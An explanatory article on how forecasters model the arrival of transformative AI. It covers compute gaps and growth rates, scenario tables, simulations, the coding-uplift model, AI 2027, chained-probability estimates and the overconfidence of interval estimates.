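# Representing order-of-magnitude disagreement in models of when transformative AI arrives

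## How timeline models work and where estimates differ by factors of ten

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers, economists and forecasting groups have estimated when it, or a milestone close to it, will arrive, and their dates range from 2027 into the next century. Many of them use a timeline model, which takes a measure of AI progress, sets the level that a milestone requires, and calculates when the trend will reach that level. Some of the inputs are very uncertain. Informed people's estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative system differ by factors of a thousand, a million or more, and forecasters must decide how to handle that spread when they give a date or a probability.

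### What the forecasts are about

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that drives a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, then gave a fuller definition with three conditions, any one of which is enough. First, AI could perform every function of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. Second, AI could do, unaided and at about human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs in 2016 or over half of world wages. Third, an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself. Karnofsky wanted a looser term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that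 can do any intellectual task a person can. A system that sped up science enormously but did little else well would still count as transformative. Because the definition was loose, most people who encountered it misunderstood it, as Muehlhauser later acknowledged in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*.

Nobody could name the exact day transformative AI arrived, so forecasters usually predict milestones that are easier to recognise. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses several milestones of increasing capability. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher can replace a company's human AI researchers, including the best ones. Top-expert-dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

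The choice of milestone can move a date by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Others were asked the same about every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. The two dates ought to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, but the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The questions differed in other ways too. The one about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which the one about occupations did not, and only the latter followed questions about specific jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. The form of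 the question also affected forecasts for the same milestone. Researchers who supplied years for given probabilities put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities for given years put it 34 years away.

Forecasters may also have different stages of the same development in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a capability's first existence, probably inside the company that built it, its wide use, and its measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. Productivity gains appeared across American manufacturing two to four decades after it first adopted electricity, though software spreads much faster, so the lag may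 not be the same for AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people put dates on, including the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

To be comparable, forecasts must also assume the same conditions. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who assigns a significant probability to a war or a moratorium could accept every number in the project's model and still give a later date.

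### A requirement, a present level and a growth rate

Most timeline models, even elaborate ones, combine three estimates: how much of some quantity the milestone requires, how much AI has now, and how fast that amount is growing. The quantity is often effective compute, meaning training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Engineers count computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a training run of 10^25 FLOP does what 2 × 10^25 FLOP did before.

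Effective compute grows by multiplication, so forecasters measure it in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and six are a factor of a million. On a logarithmic scale every factor of ten takes up the same distance: the step from 10^25 to 10^26 is as long as the step from 10^40 to 10^41, and growth at a constant yearly rate plots as a straight line. Write G for the gap, the orders of magnitude still needed, and g for the growth rate, the orders of magnitude added per year. After T years the level has risen by g × T orders of magnitude. The milestone arrives when that rise equals the gap, so

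T = G / g

In an invented example, the best guess for G is 6 and the best guess for g is 0.6. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, every year, and T is 6 / 0.6, or 10 years. This checks out because ten quadruplings multiply the starting level by 1,048,576, which is close to the required factor of a million.

Actual growth rates are close to this or higher. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computation used to train leading models has alone grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, or 0.6 to 0.8 orders of magnitude. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, assumes that computation grows 2.6-fold a year in the near term and that algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. Multiplied together, these rates give 13-fold growth a year, or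 1.1 orders of magnitude.

Estimates differ most on how much training computation is required. In the 2020 biological anchors model, as summarised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the median estimates run from about 10^28 to about 10^41 FLOP, depending on which comparison with the brain or with evolution one accepts. Dividing this spread of 13 orders of magnitude, a factor of ten trillion, by a growth rate g of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year gives a difference of about 22 years in the date. That is a much more manageable disagreement, though still large enough to affect whether the problem is urgent or can be left to the next generation.

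Other models set the requirement differently. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts from the compute needed to train a model to imitate human reasoning, and treats the result as a soft upper bound because someone may find a method that needs less. Epoch AI then adjusts the estimate to account for training runs of around 10^25 FLOP that had not produced transformative AI. The AI Futures Project has extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete and, more recently, how much AI speeds up programmers. These approaches use different units, but each still requires estimates of how much progress remains and how fast it is happening.

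### Ranges, percentiles and tails

Percentiles show how unsure the forecaster is about G, which a single best guess of 6 does not. In the invented example, the 10th percentile of G is 2, the median (the 50th percentile) is 6, and the 90th percentile is 18. The forecaster therefore sees a 10% chance that less than a hundredfold increase in effective compute is enough, a 50% chance that less than a millionfold increase is enough, and a 10% chance that it takes an increase of more than 10^18, or a billion billion. For g, the same three percentiles are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, which correspond to effective compute growing about twofold, fourfold and sixteenfold each year.

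Both ranges are symmetrical in ratios. From 2 to 6 is a factor of three, and so is 6 to 18. A lognormal distribution has this property because the logarithm of the quantity follows an ordinary bell curve. The quantity itself can never fall below zero, and its distribution has a long tail of high values. With the percentiles above, a lognormal G has its most likely value near 2.9, its median at 6 and its mean near 8.7, and there is about a 3% chance that the gap exceeds 30. An ordinary bell curve with the same median and 10th percentile would have its 90th percentile at 10 instead of 18.

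Readers can easily misread a lognormal distribution for G because G is already an exponent. It implies a much wider range of computation than a lognormal distribution for the FLOP requirement itself, which would make G normally distributed.

Forecast dates are also usually skewed towards later years. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Divided by American presidential terms, the forecast put 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% on everything from January 2037 onwards. Quoting only the 2030 median leaves out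 both this late tail and the 10% chance Kokotajlo gave to arrival within about a year.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Two people may accept the same formula and disagree over a number in it. If one puts G at 2 and the other at 18, and both put g at 0.6, their dates are 3 years and 30 years away. Measurement does not always settle such disagreements. Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude depending on what one measures and how. But evidence can sometimes change an input. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters cut the task length they thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one, and cut their estimate of the doubling time for AI's task length from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. On a plain exponential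 trend, dividing the requirement by three saves 1.6 doublings, or about seven months at the new pace, so both changes mattered.

People also disagree over which equations to use, which is called structural uncertainty. T = G / g holds only while g stays constant. If AI speeds up AI research, g rises and the formula's date is too late. If money or electricity runs short, g falls and the date is too early. The AI Futures Model, the group's main simulation, has 33 parameters, while the model in METR's note has 8. The two also treat automation differently. In METR's model, AI approaches full automation of AI research but never reaches it, while the AI Futures Model includes a level of capability at which AI does all the coding.

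A disagreement about a parameter's value can also be a disagreement about the form of the model. One parameter of the AI Futures Model determines whether successive doublings of task length get easier, and therefore the shape of the curve. According to METR's note, changing this parameter alone could shift the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Forecasts for different milestones can look like a difference of opinion when there is none. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave chances of 35% to 65% for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Someone who saw the first forecast in one newspaper and a 35% in another might think they came from opposing camps.

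Lastly, disagreement between people is a different thing from the uncertainty of one person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published separate forecasts in August for the same milestone, the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
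| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three have since moved to earlier dates. In these forecasts, their medians are 26 months apart, while Lifland's own range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, covers 43 years. Three people who were each certain of their own date could have produced the same spread of medians, so that spread is a poor measure of how unsure each person is. The three nearly agree about the early end, where their 10th percentiles fall within five months of each other, but disagree by forty years about the late end. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

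### Three ways to represent the disagreement

To build a scenario table, the forecaster picks a few point estimates for each uncertain input, runs the model once for each combination and lists the results. With g at 0.6, a G of 6 gives 10 years and a G of 18 gives 30. Each resulting date or probability holds if the inputs in its row are right. The table contains no overall probability unless the forecaster also weights the rows.

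In a Monte Carlo simulation, every uncertain input gets a probability distribution. A computer draws one value for each input at random, runs the model, records the date, and repeats this thousands of times. In the invented example, one draw might be a G of 4 and a g of 0.8, which gives 5 years, and the next a G of 12 and a g of 0.4, which gives 30. METR's note uses distributions for its inputs too. For instance, it puts the share of AI research tasks that AI had automated by January 2026 between a quarter and a half. The output is a distribution of dates, which gives a median, any other percentile, or the chance of arrival before a given year. These results hold only if the model's equations are right.

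Pooling combines several people's forecasts into one distribution. Grace and colleagues had each researcher give three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would outperform people at every task. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, keeps a running pool that members can update at any time. In July 2026 its median for the first "weakly general" AI system, by the platform's own criteria, was September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. Its median for the first "general" system was November 2030. A pool gives probabilities by date without requiring participants to share a model or even use one.

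Forecasters often mix these practices. For the August forecasts, each member of the AI Futures team weighted three ways of setting the Automated Coder's requirement, and the simulation combined them into a single distribution for that person.

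## Building and reading a table of point-estimate scenarios

With a low, a central and a high value for each input, the scenario table for the invented example has nine waiting times, in years, one for each gap G divided by each growth rate g:

| | g = 1.2 | g = 0.6 | g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| G = 6 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| G = 18 | 15 | 30 | 60 |

A three-row version of the table would show a fast case of 1.7 years, a central case of 10 and a slow case of 60. The full grid is more useful because it shows the effect of each disagreement separately. Going from the smallest gap to the largest makes the wait nine times as long, while going from the fastest growth to the slowest makes it only four times as long. A forecaster with a month for research should probably spend it on the gap, G.

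The grid contains no probabilities, and readers may wrongly infer them from it. The waits of 1.7 and 60 years are not the 10th and 90th percentiles of the date, even though the forecaster calculated them from the 10th and 90th percentiles of each input. The 1.7-year wait requires a small gap and fast growth together, which is less likely than either alone. The share of cells under a given wait is not a probability either, because it depends on which rows the forecaster includes. Two of the nine waits are under four years, or 22%. Adding a row for a G of 1 would make it five of twelve, or 42%, without any change in the forecaster's beliefs.

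Tables also grow quickly as inputs are added. Three values for each of three inputs make 27 rows, and three values for each of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model would make more than five quadrillion. For any sizeable model, the forecaster has to choose which combinations to show, and readers don't see the rest.

### A three-input model of coding uplift

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a model of coding uplift that is simple enough to work by hand. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues subtract 1 from the uplift and assume that the result doubles at regular intervals until AI qualifies as an Automated Coder. They prefer uplift to the length of coding tasks because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would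 provide than of how long a task it would need to be able to complete.

The three inputs are the present uplift (U), the doubling time in months (D) and the uplift at the milestone (M):

months remaining = D × log₂[(M − 1) / (U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a milestone uplift of 20x. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or a little over 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

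People disagree most about the present uplift. The table below keeps the milestone at 20x and varies the other two inputs:

| Present uplift | Basis | Doublings needed | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | METR experiment, new participants | 8.89 | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2x | METR experiment, returning participants | 6.57 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
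| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 4.25 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4x | Anthropic staff survey | 2.66 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The faster doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken at face value, that is a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened it to 3.5 months because the newest model in the survey was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly.

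An uplift of 2x is less than twice an uplift of 1.04x, but it brings the date forward by almost two years because the model extrapolates the uplift minus 1. That quantity is 1 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, a difference of a factor of 25. Between 1.04x and 4x the factor is 75, so a modest-looking disagreement about programmers' speed becomes one of nearly two orders of magnitude. The milestone's uplift matters much less. The full AI Futures Model puts it at 32x in the median case, and using 32x instead of 20x delays the central date by less than four months.

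The low figures come from an experiment that METR (2026) reported in February. Fifty-seven experienced open-source developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. With AI, new participants took 4% less time, an uplift of 1.04x, and developers who had also been in METR's 2025 study took 18% less, or about 1.2x. METR considers these results a likely lower bound. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. The developers also worked on open-source projects, whereas the model is about engineers inside AI companies.

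Both results had wide confidence intervals, each extending to tasks taking 9% longer with AI. If that were the true effect, the uplift would be about 0.92x, and the uplift minus 1 would be negative, so repeated doubling would never bring it to 19. A row of point estimates doesn't show that the formula gives April 2030 for an uplift of 1.04x but no date for an uplift a few percentage points lower.

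The 4x figure has different problems. It comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety. Technical staff estimated how productive they were with the model compared with having no AI assistance. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. An earlier Anthropic survey, about Claude Opus 4.6, had only 16 respondents, whose estimates ranged from 1.3x to 8x. With a five-month doubling time, that range alone would put the Automated Coder anywhere from March 2027 to February 2029.

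Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess for the present uplift of only 1.55x for technical work as a whole and 1.75x for research engineering. It puts the median for the Automated Coder four years away and says a true 4x uplift would cut this to about 1.3 years. The three-input model gives 13 months for a 4x uplift, which is close to Redwood's figure. But for 1.75x it gives July 2028, which is less than two years from August 2026, not four. Redwood Research and Kokotajlo must therefore disagree about more than the present uplift.

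When a table takes one row from each source, some of the spread in its estimates comes from the sources measuring different things. In a May survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how much less time tasks take) and value (how much more useful the work is). Speed can overstate the benefit if people use AI for quick extra jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and it can miss the benefit of tasks that were not feasible before. Redwood Research's guesses use another definition, in which AI assistance is worth 4x if a company would gain as much from having its staff do everything four times as fast without AI.

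The measurements are also from different months, but the calculation starts all of them in August. If METR's 1.04x was right for February and the quantity was doubling every five months, it had more than doubled by August, and the date in the first row should be November 2029 instead of April 2030. The Anthropic survey took place in April, and starting from then would move its date from September 2027 to May 2027.

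Whoever fills in a table should choose the values before seeing the dates, though this is hard to do. Lifland and colleagues tried to avoid looking at results while they set their parameters, but Lifland had seen the simple model's output before choosing his uplift numbers, and the group acknowledged that all three of them might have leaned towards their existing views. Kokotajlo also estimated parameters for two other methods, based on task length and on AI companies' revenue, and got nearly the same date from all three methods. He took this as some reason for confidence, and it is, but his general picture of AI progress informed all three sets of numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between different people's independent estimates.

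### AI 2027 and the likeliest next step

A single scenario can also be written as a story. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month narrative in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then much of its research. The narrative is in effect one row of a table with all the intermediate steps written out.

Many readers treated the story as a timetable. In it, AI reached 65% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by August 2025. Real models came close in late September. One reader reasoned that this had taken five months instead of four, concluded that progress was 25% slower than in the story, and moved the dramatic events of January 2027 to June. Another put the delay at 40% to 50%. A third, who remembered when forecasts only said "in the twenty-first century sometime", was amused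 to see people arguing over two weeks.

But the story was faster than its authors' medians. According to one of them, it was close to the year most of the group considered most likely, 2027 or 2028. Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time was 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030, although the group's simulation gave December 2028. When a forecast is skewed towards later years, its most likely year can be earlier than its median, and a reader who took 2027 as the authors' median was wrong by up to three years.

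The way such a story is written can make its dates even earlier. Kokotajlo has described the process as repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next. Suppose a milestone requires five sequential steps, each with a 50% chance of taking half a year, a 30% chance of taking one year and a 20% chance of taking two. A writer who picks the most likely duration for every step reaches the milestone in two and a half years. That is the fastest possible outcome, and its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The most likely total is four and a half years, with a probability of 17%, because at least one step usually takes longer than half a year.

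A sequence of most likely choices can produce a result quite unlike a typical one. For example, if each pixel in an image independently has a 51% chance of being black, the most probable image is entirely black, but nearly every image generated this way is about half white.

Always picking the most likely next step can also leave out events that should be expected eventually. Any given algorithmic breakthrough is unlikely in any given month, so a writer following the rule strictly might never include one, even while believing that several will come. One of the *AI 2027* authors gave this as a reason for not following the rule strictly. The group combined step-by-step guesses with adjustments to make the whole story plausible, and included specific breakthroughs because they assumed some would occur. This probably reduced the bias towards early dates, but no one can tell by how much.

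The narrative has worked rather well for checking progress afterwards, whereas a bare date of 2028 could not have been checked until then. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues judged that events had moved at about 70% to 90% of the story's pace. If events continued at 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo calculated that a pace of 60% would put its arrival in early 2028.

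### Multiplying probabilities along a chain

Some forecasters chain together single probabilities instead of durations. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) divided the question into ten events and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones happened. Their demanding milestone was AI that could do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour.

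| Event by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production expand massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
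| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

For 2100 they gave 41%.

The product is tiny mainly because it has ten factors, most of which are not especially pessimistic. Ten probabilities of 90% multiply to 35%, and ten of 80% multiply to 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked whether this made their framework a trick. They concluded that it was fair, provided they had not overlooked other routes to the milestone and had estimated each event's probability assuming the earlier ones had happened. Critics objected on both points.

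The 16% step contains a disagreement over orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, and allowed that early AGI might need anything from about 10^16 to 10^25. They then compared this range with the likely price of computing and reduced the result to a single probability. One critic thought their central estimate was far too high. The critic pointed out that self-driving cars ran on about 10^14 FLOP per second, and that driving surely uses more than a millionth of the brain. Sanders found this a good argument but resisted it, because the cars still coped poorly with unfamiliar places and unusual situations. He did say that he could be persuaded to go somewhat lower, and that lowering the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the step. Raising the step to between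 26% and 36% raises the final answer from 0.4% to between 0.6% and 0.9%, so even a hundredfold cut in the most disputed input leaves the answer below the 1% in the paper's title.

The same critic mainly objected that the steps compensate for one another. Better algorithms need less computation, and cleverer AI can manage with clumsier robots, so the milestone does not require success at every step. As an analogy, the critic noted that if five quantities each follow a bell curve, their sum has a one-in-two chance of exceeding its average, but requiring all five to exceed their own averages lowers the chance to one in thirty-two. Sanders replied that the paper did consider a wide range of possible compute requirements, and that the factors were easier to forecast separately than together.

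Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had a better answer to the charge that they had multiplied the probabilities as if the events were independent. They had already assumed a world close to transformative AGI when they gave 46% for chips and power, and would have given a much lower figure otherwise. But it is unclear whether people can imagine such a world well. The 70% for war was based largely on the danger of losing Taiwan's chip factories, but if chip production has expanded massively, as they assumed in the previous step, much of it may be elsewhere. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that they may have relied too much on today's distribution of factories.

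The most damaging objection was that the last five steps are all ways for progress to be derailed, while the list has no events that might speed it up. A critic added three: an international race, an expensive superintelligence that solves the remaining scientific problems, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. If each has a 5% chance, there is a 14% chance that at least one happens. If any one is enough to bring transformative AGI by 2043, the total probability becomes 14.2%, about 35 times the original. Even at 1% each, the total is about 3%. These figures were illustrative, and a race or a boom might well not be enough on its own. But Sanders agreed that the paper had not explicitly allowed for such events, that including them gives much higher numbers, and that it was very reasonable to include them.

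Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, since one can make almost anything look improbable by adding enough stages. The usual example is Nate Silver's six-stage estimate of Donald Trump's chances in the Republican primaries, which Trump won. A defender of the method answered that one or two bad examples do not discredit it, and that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of such stages to predict how many visitors will become customers, with decent results. But a visitor must pass through every stage to make a purchase, and a business can count how many do. Neither is true of most steps on the way to transformative AI, where a failed step may only cause a delay and nobody has a record of earlier attempts. The 0.4% estimate is therefore better evidence of how the chain was built than of how likely transformative AI is by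 2043.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The best argument for tables is that anyone can check them. A reader who thinks the present uplift is 1.5x can put that into the three-input formula and get a new date in a minute. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to replace their ten numbers, and critics could find the faults so quickly because those numbers were in plain view. A narrative scenario adds causes, so a reader can object to a particular link in the story as well as to the final date. A well-labelled table also presents several scenarios without predicting which one will come true.

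Some authors use scenarios for planning and deliberately avoid forecasting. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five futures for policymakers, which differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how many organisations control the most advanced systems. They range from a plateau in AI's capabilities to a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI. Each has a year-by-year storyline and more than one ending. The plateau can end in 2029 with cheap, useful and widely available AI, or in a wave of cybercrime after someone strips the safeguards from a freely downloadable model.

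The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the five scenarios, has explained how it chose them. The team began with 25 factors that might matter to policymakers and kept nine, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether the United States leads China by less than a year. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. It then discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity. One discarded combination had powerful, freely downloadable models that nobody misuses on a large scale. The team left it out because misuse matters more to policymakers, and said it did not consider the combination unlikely. Readers therefore cannot infer probabilities by counting the scenarios or the endings.

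Detailed stories let readers discard a scenario early. In the plateau scenario, progress in AI capabilities has levelled off by late 2026. But that year, with the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities began rising at least 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic warned that the exact ratio depended on which benchmarks and dates it used, but if progress had been levelling off, the index would have risen more slowly than before.

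Climate scientists had already argued over whether scenarios need probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published forty scenarios of future greenhouse-gas emissions and declined to rank them by likelihood. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001. He argued that policymakers cannot judge how serious a danger is without some idea of its probability, and that if experts do not provide one, less qualified people will invent their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations, but future emissions depend on social and political choices that nobody can sample. Each scenario described what would follow from certain assumptions, and they argued that experts' odds on those assumptions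 would look scientific without being so.

Their argument fits some inputs of a timeline model better than others. Whether governments halt the construction of data centres is a choice, and a forecaster can reasonably show the date with and without a halt. How much computation a milestone requires is an unknown fact, and an informed person can be more or less confident about it. Schneider had the stronger case for inputs like that, because readers who aren't given probabilities can still infer them by counting rows.

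Weights solve that problem with little extra work. If the forecaster in the invented example gives the low, central and high values of each input weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, and treats the inputs as independent, the chance of a wait under four years is 19%. Adding the row for a G of 1, and splitting the 25% weight on a G of 2 between the two rows, raises that chance to 22%. Without weights, adding the same row raised the share of cells under four years from 22% to 42%.

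## Choosing a range and a shape for each disputed input

Weights of 25%, 50% and 25% on gaps of 2, 6 and 18 still leave out every other value, though anyone who finds both 6 and 18 plausible would also find 11 plausible. A continuous probability distribution covers the values between and beyond these three. To build one, the forecaster must decide which inputs need a range, which percentiles to state, which scale and shape to use, how far the tails extend, and which inputs are correlated.

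### Finding the inputs that matter

Few models need a careful distribution for every input. A forecaster can find the inputs that need one by varying each in turn, with the others held at their medians, and seeing how far the date moves. In the three-input model of coding uplift, varying the milestone's uplift made little difference to the date, but varying the present uplift across its disputed range moved it by more than two and a half years. The present uplift therefore deserves most of the forecaster's effort.

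How much an input appears to matter depends on how far the forecaster varies it. If the forecaster only tries values inside a range already chosen, an input with too narrow a range will seem unimportant, and nothing will prompt the forecaster to widen it. A cruder but safer first test is to multiply and divide every uncertain input by the same generous factor, such as three.

### Asking for percentiles and making them wide enough

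The forecaster should state percentiles before choosing a curve. Otherwise, the choice of curve may determine the percentiles, as it did when an ordinary bell curve put the gap's 90th percentile at 10 instead of 18.

Most people's ranges are too narrow. Moore and Healy call this overprecision, or excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. In a typical experiment, researchers ask participants for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and for a range they are 90% sure contains it. In most studies, between 30% and 60% of these ranges contain the right answer. Soll and Klayman (2004) found ranges that were 40% as wide as they should have been. That fits a hit rate of about half, because if errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the truth half the time is 41% as wide as one that contains it 90% of the time.

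Experts are overconfident in their ranges too. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and students at a Californian university about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth, but as *Overconfidence over the lifespan* points out, experts also tend to give narrower ranges, which offsets that advantage.

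One explanation is that people don't take "90% sure" literally. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) had participants give 90% ranges for quantities such as the population of Spain. When the participants then estimated how likely those ranges were to be right, they gave much lower figures, such as 50%. But misunderstanding the question is probably only part of the explanation, because overprecision also appears when nobody mentions a range. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, participants gave a single number and were penalized differently for guessing too high and too low. They shifted their guesses less than they should have, given how little they knew.

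The form of a question greatly affects how overconfident people are. Soll and Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers than when they gave ranges. People giving ranges do better when they state the two ends separately, first a number they are 95% sure is too low, then one they are 95% sure is too high.

Drawing a whole distribution reduces overconfidence less than one might expect. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, found that people's distributions roughly matched how much the real quantity varied from case to case, but people didn't widen them to allow for their own uncertainty about where the real distribution lay. They knew they were uncertain but didn't know how to include it. A forecaster who uses the year-to-year scatter of a past growth rate as the range makes the same mistake, because the scatter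 doesn't include any doubt about whether those data are the right ones.

In a dissertation on overprecision, Haran calls it the form of overconfidence hardest to correct. Practice helps if the feedback is immediate and unambiguous, but people forecasting transformative AI don't get that kind of feedback.

Teigen and Jørgensen's second question gives forecasters a quick check on their ranges. After writing down a set of 80% ranges, a forecaster can estimate how many out of ten will contain the truth. If the answer is five, they are 50% ranges. In the invented example, if the range of 2 to 18 for the gap G is really a 50% range, then the 80% range with the same lognormal shape and median of 6 is 0.7 to 48. At a growth rate of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, the wait then ranges from a little over 1 year to about 80 years, rather than from 3 to 30.

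Applying this correction automatically would be crude, because most of the experiments asked about general knowledge, and someone who has studied an input for months may have allowed for more ways of being wrong. But given the experimental results, a narrow range still needs to be justified.

### Scales and units

A logarithmic scale is usually right for a quantity that informed people dispute by factors of ten. A uniform distribution from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP puts 90% of its probability above 10^40, which few modelers would intend. A log-uniform distribution over the same range gives each of the 13 orders of magnitude an equal probability of just under 8%.

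Growth rates are trickier because there are two natural ways to state them. Doubling every six months is the same as two doublings a year, but a symmetric range around one is lopsided around the other:

| Range | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Time for 4.25 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric in doubling time | 2 to 10 months | 6 to 1.2 | 8.5 to 42.5 months |
| Symmetric in doublings a year | 4.3 to 10 months | 2.8 to 1.2 | 18 to 42.5 months |

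Kokotajlo's median estimates for coding uplift required 4.25 doublings, so for him the choice of unit would move the early end by more than nine months. Both rows have the same centre and slow end, so a forecaster could easily write down either one without noticing the difference. A bell curve is worse still, because one with 2 and 10 months as its 10th and 90th percentiles gives a 2.7% chance of a negative doubling time.

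A lognormal distribution avoids the mismatch, because if the doubling time is lognormal, so is the number of doublings a year. But it can still have a long tail of very short doubling times. In the simulation behind *AI 2027*, one doubling time had a 10th percentile of half a month and a 90th percentile of 18 months, which gives a lognormal with a median of 3 months. In about one draw in 130, AI progress doubles every three days or faster, and a milestone five doublings away would arrive in about two weeks or less.

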